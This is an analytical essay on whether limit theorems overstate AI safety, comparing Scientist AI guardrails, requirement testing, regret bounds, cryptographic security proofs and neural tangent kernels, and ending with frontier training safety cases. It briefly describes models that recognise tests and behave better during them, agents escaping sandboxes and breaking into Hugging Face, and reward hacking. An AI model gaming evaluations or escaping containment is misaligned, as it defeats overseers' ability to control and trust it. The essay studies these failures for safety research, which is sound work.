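The argument does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or compute. This omission matters if a single error can be disastrous. Suppose H is an explosion that occurs if the guardrail approves one particular command, and 1% of predictors approve it. R_shell is then about 1%, and the bound can't fall below that unless training makes the error less common. The paper also excludes deliberate misuse, attacks through malicious queries, the safety of agents that use the predictor, and interactions between deployed predictors. Its accuracy claims are still asymptotic, with no corrections for finite data or compute.

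The theorem also uses the posterior to determine which predictors are dangerous. If the data are too limited for P_n to predict a hazard, a predictor that ignores the hazard counts as safe. The paper says its theorems don't settle whether P_n predicts the hazards that matter. This is a problem if P_n is badly wrong, as in the scenario of the malign universal prior and its simulated beings. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior containing a malicious agent would predict the harm that agent causes, so the guardrail would withhold the answer. That requires the posterior to describe the agent's effects on our world correctly, so the guardrail would fail if the dominant hypothesis falsely predicted no harm.

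### What would test the two constants

A developer has no realistic way to test a bound of one in a billion directly. If they trained 1,000 predictors independently and found none dangerous, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below 0.3%. Supporting a bound of one in a billion at the same confidence would take about three billion training runs. Sampling random starting weights doesn't help much in measuring R_shell either, because an untrained network almost never has a loss as low as a trained one's.

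Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands. If researchers found many in one band, they could reject the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. To investigate C_bad, researchers could compare predictors with similar losses and check whether their gradients, or other properties that influence training, reveal which ones are dangerous. If they do, training might find the dangerous ones by accident.

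A small artificial world would allow a more informative experiment, because researchers could calculate the exact posterior and identify dangerous predictors with certainty. They could define harms that require two, four or eight coordinated errors, and train thousands of predictors on each. If the argument is right, the dangerous share within each band should fall steeply as the number of required errors grows, and training should not reverse the fall. Researchers could also reward a comparison group for causing the harm, to check that the experiment can detect a large C_bad. If one shared mistake regularly produced all eight errors, the argument for a small R_shell would be seriously weakened. A good result would not show whether large networks behave the same way.

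Work on training dynamics might also show whether training favours dangerous predictors, without anyone having to estimate a one-in-a-billion probability directly. UK AISI points out that training runs with identical architectures can end in very different solutions, some of which memorise while others generalise. It wants to know which training conditions lead to which solutions, and whether developers can monitor a few summary measurements and intervene in time.

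### Bounds from counting and from testing

Ordinary learning theory already has finite-sample bounds. The simplest counts the possible predictors. If a predictor takes b bits to describe and a developer trains it on m independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap between its training error and its true error is at most

√((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

A network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 billion bits to describe. With ten billion training examples, the formula allows a gap of about 74 percentage points between the network's training error and its true error. If the network made errors on 5% of its training examples, its true error rate could be as high as 79%. That bound is useless for a yes-or-no question, where a coin toss is wrong only half the time. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 55 trillion examples.

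Compression can help because the formula depends on the description's length. If the developer could compress the same network to 1% of its size, the gap would fall to about 0.074. The developer must choose the compression method before seeing the data, and the guarantee covers the compressed network, which still has to perform well. More refined measures of complexity exist, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Alignment via Generalization* that they often give bounds too loose to explain how well modern neural networks generalise.

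Testing on fresh examples gives a much better bound. The 18,445 examples that were enough to estimate the chatbot's error rate to within one percentage point are enough for a network of any size. Covering every stage of training takes surprisingly few additional examples. For a million saved versions of the network, 87,522 examples are enough to estimate all the error rates to within one point at once, provided the test examples never influence training.

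So a guarantee about average error is fairly easy to extend to every stage of training when someone knows the right answers. But the theory of Scientist AI is meant for cases where nobody can check the answers, or where failures are too rare to show up in a test. A small average error also gives little assurance if a system can choose where to fail.

### Testing whether a system meets unseen requirements

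A test can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose a self-driving car learns by imitating people, and one situation in a million is hazardous. If a new version reduces the training loss by 0.001 in ordinary traffic but raises it by 100 in hazards, its average loss will still be lower, because the hazards add only 0.0001 to the average. More test drives on the same roads will show the same improvement in the average.

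Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest representing what people want as a large collection of separate requirements. Each has its own measure of loss, its own distribution of situations and its own maximum acceptable loss. So a self-driving car, for example, can't make up for failing to avoid hazards by imitating human drivers more smoothly. They call the framework Aligned-PAC learning, after the PAC bounds of learning theory. Its main question is whether a system that meets the requirements used in training will also meet others it hasn't seen.

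The paper proves a finite bound for testing a finished system. A tester draws requirements at random from the full collection, tries the system on fresh examples of each, and accepts it only if its average loss is acceptable on every one. If losses range from 0 to 1, a tester who wants to be 95% sure of rejecting any system that violates more than 1% of requirements by more than 0.1 needs 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in total, regardless of the network's size.

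The system must not change in response to the test. If a developer tested 20 unacceptable versions on independent samples and released the first to pass, the chance of releasing one of them could be as high as 64%. Each test would need 1,199 requirements instead of 600 to allow for 20 attempts. To certify the stricter standard that a system seriously violates no more than one requirement in a billion, the tester would need about six billion requirements.

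Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method that repeatedly puts more weight on the requirements a system meets least well. It assumes that some available model satisfies every requirement by a margin, and that ordinary training can find a good model for any weighting of the requirements. With 1,000 requirements and an effective margin of 0.1, the theorem needs 31,695 rounds, each of which trains a model. The final system picks one of these models at random each time someone uses it. The guarantee covers the models' average loss, so a few of them could still be very bad.

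That theorem applies only to the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a system must learn from before it will probably meet the rest. The testing bound covers unseen requirements, but only those in the collection. If the developers forgot to include a requirement not to hide errors, drawing more requirements from the same collection would not reveal the omission. An AI system could help write the requirements, but it might have the same blind spots as the system under test. The theorem also assumes that the test examples represent the situations of interest. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them could therefore pass and still fail in use.

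### Regret when some mistakes are permanent

An agent that learns while it acts can do lasting damage before it has learned enough, and tests of a fixed system don't measure that damage. In her learning-theoretic agenda, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy seeks bounds on regret that include these early losses. One version is Bayesian regret, which averages the loss over all the environments the agent considers possible, weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

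No algorithm can guarantee low regret if it has to risk a trap with no information about which action leads to it. Suppose an agent must press one of two identical switches. One lets it earn one unit per step for 1,000 steps, while the other ends the run at once. An agent that knew which switch was which would earn all 1,000 units, but this one earns 500 on average whatever it does, so its average regret is 500 units.

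An advisor can reduce this loss, as in the delegative reinforcement learning discussed in the replies to Cohen's post. If asking a question loses one unit and the advisor knows which switch is safe, the expected loss falls from 500 units to one. If the advisor picks the wrong switch 1% of the time, the expected loss is about 11 units, mostly from runs that end immediately because the advisor was wrong.

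Such results are also difficult to apply to real systems. UK AISI wants guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware used for leading AI models, not for theoretical agents such as Solomonoff inductors. It asks whether researchers can find a way of writing hypotheses that favours simple ones and makes planning practical. The agent would have to compute both its best plan and its Bayesian regret in time polynomial in the length of the description. For a 100-bit description, an algorithm whose running time grew with the cube of the length would take about a million steps, whereas one that tried every 100-bit possibility would take about 10^30.

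An agent of this kind would still face the problem of the two switches, because its best plan without an advisor would lose 500 units on average. But it could calculate that loss before pressing either switch, and its developers could then decide whether to let it continue. UK AISI also asks whether systems can decline unsafe or uncertain tasks while keeping their total regret within a limit. But training gets no feedback on how the system would have answered the tasks it declines, and these may be the ones it most needs to learn from.

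## Whether limit theorems make proposals look safer than they are

Some critics of asymptotic guarantees also argue that a theorem leads people to trust a proposal more than the theorem justifies. Kimmo Eriksson tested something close to this in an experiment reported in *The nonsense math effect* (2012). He asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two published papers from their abstracts. He had added an equation from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts, where it made no sense. People tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher, except those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

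If this carries over to AI safety, alignment researchers are probably harder to mislead than officials or executives who read about their work. But Eriksson's participants were rating papers in anthropology and sociology, not deciding whether to trust a system. Cryptographers have used proofs to help make that kind of decision for decades.

### A security proof with nothing to offer at ordinary sizes

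A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a much longer sequence that should look random. An attacker tries to tell its output from true randomness, and cryptographers define security against such attacks in two ways. A generator is asymptotically secure if every polynomial-time attack's advantage over guessing shrinks faster than any power of 1/n as the seed length n grows. It is concretely secure, for a stated time T and advantage ε, if no attack that runs for at most T has an advantage greater than ε. Sidorenko and Schoenmakers (2005) point out in *Concrete Security of the Blum-Blum-Shub Pseudorandom Generator* that the asymptotic definition gives a user little information about any particular seed length or attacker.

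Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub published a generator of pseudorandom bits in 1986. The user multiplies two secret primes to get a modulus, N, then squares a starting value, divides by N and outputs the last bit of the remainder. Squaring that remainder and repeating the process gives the next bit. With N = 77 and a starting value of 3, the remainders are 9, 4, 16 and 25, which give the bits 1, 0, 0 and 1, and then the remainders repeat. In practice, users choose an N hundreds of digits long.

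The security proof is a reduction that turns any successful attack on the generator into a method of factoring N, which nobody knows how to do quickly. For asymptotic security, the reduction only has to run in polynomial time, so it may run the attack a trillion times or more. This repetition doesn't matter in the limit, because the estimated time needed to factor N grows faster than any polynomial. But when N has a fixed size, the repetition can add so much time that the proof no longer rules out a practical attack.

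Suppose a user wants 2^20 bits, about a million, and wants to rule out attacks with an advantage of 1/2. They choose a modulus of 1,024 bits, a standard size for cryptography based on factoring when Sidorenko and Schoenmakers wrote. By Sidorenko and Schoenmakers' estimate, factoring it would take about 2^78 clock cycles. A 1988 proof by Alexi and colleagues, which established asymptotic security, then rules out only attacks that take less than a billionth of one clock cycle. The tightest reduction for a generator that outputs one bit at a time, which Fischlin and Schnorr published in 2000, rules out attacks with running time

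T ≤ L(n) / (6n · log₂n · M²/ε²) − 128n · (M²/ε²) · log₂(8nM/ε)

where n is now the length of the modulus in bits, M the length of the output and L(n) the cost of factoring. With the user's numbers, the first term is about 1.4 million clock cycles, or roughly a thousandth of a second on a one-gigahertz processor. The second term is about 2 × 10^19. The bound is therefore negative, and the theorem rules out no attack at all. It is still negative at 2,048 bits and becomes positive only at about 2,800. Ruling out attacks of 2^100 clock cycles takes about 4,900 bits.

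A better reduction cannot close most of this gap, because Fischlin and Schnorr also showed that any reduction of this kind must run the attack a minimum number of times, about 780 trillion in the example. Even a reduction that achieved this minimum could not rule out attacks lasting more than a second or so at 1,024 bits.

The best known attack on the generator with a 1,024-bit modulus is still to factor N, so none of this means that the generator is weak there. But anyone who uses it at that size is relying on cryptanalysts not having found a better attack, just as they would be if nobody had proved anything about it.

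Concrete bounds have an advantage over claims like "secure for large enough N" even when they are wrong, because readers can recalculate them. Sidorenko and Schoenmakers proved their own bound for generators that output several bits per squaring, and recommended a 6,800-bit modulus with five bits per squaring to rule out attacks of 2^100 clock cycles. Anyone with a calculator can see that their printed formula does not support the 6,800-bit recommendation, because it gives a negative number at that size and turns positive only at around 9,000 bits.

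### The dispute among cryptographers

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes used examples like this to make a general critique. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they accepted that some security proofs agree with common sense, but argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers. A companion paper, *Another Look at "Provable Security". II* (2006), discusses how hard reductions are to interpret, with the Blum-Blum-Shub generator as one example.

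The theorist Oded Goldreich replied to an early version of Koblitz and Menezes's critique in the essay *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). He thought it ridiculous to have to answer such a claim, and accused them of philosophical errors and misconceptions about theoretical research.

The history of the generator provides a more useful defence. Alexi and colleagues' bound loses a factor of M^8, while the later ones lose M² in their main term, which is an improvement by a factor of 2^120 for a million bits of output. Later researchers could tighten the first proof only because it had been published. The asymptotic result also has some value as a limit test. If factoring is hard, the result rules out a structural flaw that would let attackers succeed however large N becomes.

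The critics can point to a delay of about 20 years. Vazirani and Vazirani had a proof about the generator in 1984, but in 2005 Sidorenko and Schoenmakers wrote that it was still uncertain how to choose the size of the modulus, which is the first thing a user would ask. The tools for answering that question had existed for much of the delay. Sidorenko and Schoenmakers credit the concrete definition to Donald Knuth and to two 1996 papers, one by Bellare and Rogaway and the other by Shoup. So the shift towards concrete bounds began about a decade before Koblitz and Menezes's critique, but it was uneven.

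Explicit numbers did not solve every problem either. Koblitz and Menezes (2011), in *Another Look at Security Definitions*, observed that even elegant definitions of security leave out many types of attack. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, already had a security proof when Albrecht, Paterson and Watson attacked it in 2009. Their attack, which the proof did not cover, could recover 32 bits of a message with a probability of about one in 262,000.

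The clearest case of a proof creating false confidence is OAEP, an encryption scheme that Bellare and Rogaway introduced in 1994. Shoup reported in 2001 that people widely believed it could resist a strong kind of attack, mainly because of a supposed proof. He showed that the proof had a gap that nobody could fill for the scheme in general, although other researchers soon found a valid proof for the most important version, which uses RSA. This is good evidence that experts can trust a proof too much for years. But the problem was a mistake in the reasoning, which publishing a convergence rate would not have exposed.

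### Infinitely wide neural networks

In deep learning theory, researchers could compare a limit theorem directly with the systems it was supposed to describe. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler found that, in the limit of infinitely wide layers, a neural network's training follows a simple equation governed by a fixed function. This function, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. The result helped explain why gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, can fit the training data perfectly instead of getting stuck.

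The kernel stays fixed because no individual weight has to move far. Take a very simple network with m hidden units, each with two weights aᵢ and wᵢ that start at +1 or −1. Its output for an input x is

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ aᵢwᵢx

To raise f(1) by 1, gradient descent changes each weight by about 1/(2√m), which is 5% of its starting size with 100 hidden units and 0.05% with a million. In the limit as m grows, the output still changes as much as training requires, but the features (the quantities that the hidden units compute) stay as they were at random initialisation.

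Useful networks do not seem to work this way. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach called this regime "lazy training" in a paper they posted in December 2018. In the final version, written with Edouard Oyallon, they reported that image classifiers did worse when trained lazily, and thought it unlikely that the regime explained the successes of deep learning. Arora and colleagues (2019) calculated the exact kernel for an infinitely wide image classifier. The kernel was about 77% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, roughly six percentage points below a comparable finite network.

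In other tasks the gap can be very large. Suppose an input consists of 100 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them, but the learner does not know which three. There are 161,700 possible triples, and their products are uncorrelated with one another. A predictor in the kernel limit is a weighted sum of functions, one for each training example, that do not depend on the labels. After n examples it can therefore explain at most n/161,700 of the variation in the labels, averaged over the possible triples, so explaining 10% takes at least 16,170 examples. Checking every triple against just 30 examples would almost certainly identify the right one. The kernel predictor's bound does not apply to a network that can change its features.

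Researchers then found other infinite-width limits in which features do change. If the toy network divides by m instead of √m, and the learning rate grows to compensate, each weight has to change by roughly half its size to raise the output by one unit, however wide the network is. Greg Yang and Edward Hu (2021) worked out which scalings allow feature learning in deep networks. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues used one of these scalings to choose training settings for large models by experimenting on small ones. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, transferred the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the training.

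Both theories send the width to infinity, but the network learns features in only one of them. A proof about "the limit" may therefore describe a different limit from the one that a developer's network is approaching. Researchers identified this mismatch within months and went on to build something useful, which is evidence against the idea that limit theorems do lasting harm to a field's judgement. They could do so because anyone can measure an image classifier's accuracy. It is much harder to measure whether a very capable AI system is honest about things that nobody can check, so the same mistake could last longer in alignment.

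### How alignment papers describe their theorems

Alignment papers that prove limit results usually make the qualification easy to see. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter put "asymptotically" in the title of their BoMAI paper. The abstract of Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch describes open problems that researchers would have to solve before debate could provide a compelling argument. UK AISI has been equally frank about how far it is from building such a case.

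The abstract of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is less careful. It describes Scientist AI as trustworthy and safe by design but doesn't mention that the supporting guarantee applies to the limit of training. The later theory paper is much more open about its exclusions and about constants that nobody can compute. Papers can also overstate risks, as in Nayebi's claim that reward hacking is inevitable.

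A handful of papers cannot establish how common this is. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a more systematic but still very small count. Of ten alignment papers, nine substantively discussed limitations or remaining risk, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 0% to 28%. The papers covered human feedback, safety testing, interpretability and robustness, so the figures may not apply to theoretical work. One person did all the coding, and the full study is still under way.

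If theoretical papers are similar, readers are more likely to find a theorem that nobody outside the team has checked than one whose weaknesses the paper hides. The error in the prover-estimator theorem fits this pattern, because three of the paper's authors found it.

There is no well-documented case of a developer, regulator or commentator taking an asymptotic guarantee as assurance about a real AI system. The closest example may be LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025 with about $30 million from donors to develop Scientist AI. But donors could have had many reasons to give, including Bengio's reputation and the appeal of an AI without goals, and none has publicly cited the limit theorem as decisive.

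The absence of known cases in which a limit theorem misled people is weak evidence that the theorems are harmless. Few such theorems exist, and no leading company has said that it uses debate or similar protocols in production, so people have had little opportunity to make the mistake. A version of Eriksson's experiment could test whether the theorems make proposals look safer than they are. Researchers could show officials the same alignment proposal without a theorem, with a limit theorem, or with the theorem and a sentence stating that it gives no assurance for any amount of training now possible, and ask how likely the system is to cause serious harm in its first year. If the theorem lowered the estimates and the added sentence raised them back, the critics would be right about the problem, and better reporting would do much to fix it.

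### What developers rely on at present

The safety arguments that AI companies make for their most capable models rest on evidence other than limit theorems. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

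OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning and not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers would clean up training tasks so that they don't reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and block a run if that recognition reaches a set threshold. They would isolate models in sandboxes and attack those sandboxes to improve them, store records where agents cannot alter them, and monitor agents live. IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each safety case and any one of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

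These measures depend on observation, engineering and management rather than on a theorem about the limit, but they can still create false confidence. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. In that case, misplaced trust in an engineered safeguard contributed to real harm. A critic who thinks theorems are especially misleading has to show that they mislead people more than ordinary safeguards and tests do.

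Test results need to be read as carefully as theorems. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its training systems. Even if 300 independent attempts all failed, a success rate of just under 1% could not be ruled out, and at that rate at least one of 1,000 attempts in a run would almost certainly succeed. The result would also apply only to models about as capable as those that made the attempts. But a reader could calculate how much assurance it gives for a planned run, which is not possible with a limit theorem. OpenAI also says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, which is the gap alignment theorists hope to fill.

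### What to publish alongside a limit theorem

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as being about deployment in a given context, so a limit theorem can contribute to one only after someone supplies the figures the theorem leaves out.

Navaie proposes eight principles for research that makes safety claims. One is that the strength of a claim should match its quantified support. Others require a hostile independent replication of any major claim and a running record of what remains uncertain. Navaie also wants each result to state bluntly the conditions under which it holds. These standards are sensible, but the first counts formal proofs as quantified support, alongside effect sizes and credible intervals. This leaves a gap, because an asymptotic proof can be fully formal without containing any usable quantity.

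A paper could close the gap by stating how quickly its result approaches the limit, the smallest size at which the guarantee rules anything out, and which assumptions nobody has tested. The table lists these details for the generator and two alignment results.

| | Blum-Blum-Shub, one bit per squaring | BoMAI | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to grow or converge | The size of N | The number of episodes and the severity of the memory penalty | Training, towards equilibrium |
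| Rate | An explicit formula | None | A formula for error near equilibrium, but none for training time |
| Where the guarantee begins | About 2,800 bits, for a million bits of output and an advantage of 1/2 | An unknown episode | For 99.5% accuracy with s = 4 and d = 5, about a quarter of a millionth from equilibrium |
| Main untested assumption | Factoring is as hard as past records suggest | Accurate but non-benign models need more memory | Training gets that close, and stable arguments exist for nearly all questions |

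An official would learn more about BoMAI's readiness for use from its entries than from the theorem. The entries belong in the abstract because many readers will read only that. If the size is unknown, half a sentence there is enough to say so.

Journals and funders should not go further and reject limit theorems that don't give a useful number. That standard would have excluded Alexi and colleagues' proof, which gave users no protection at any practical size but was the starting point for later bounds that did.
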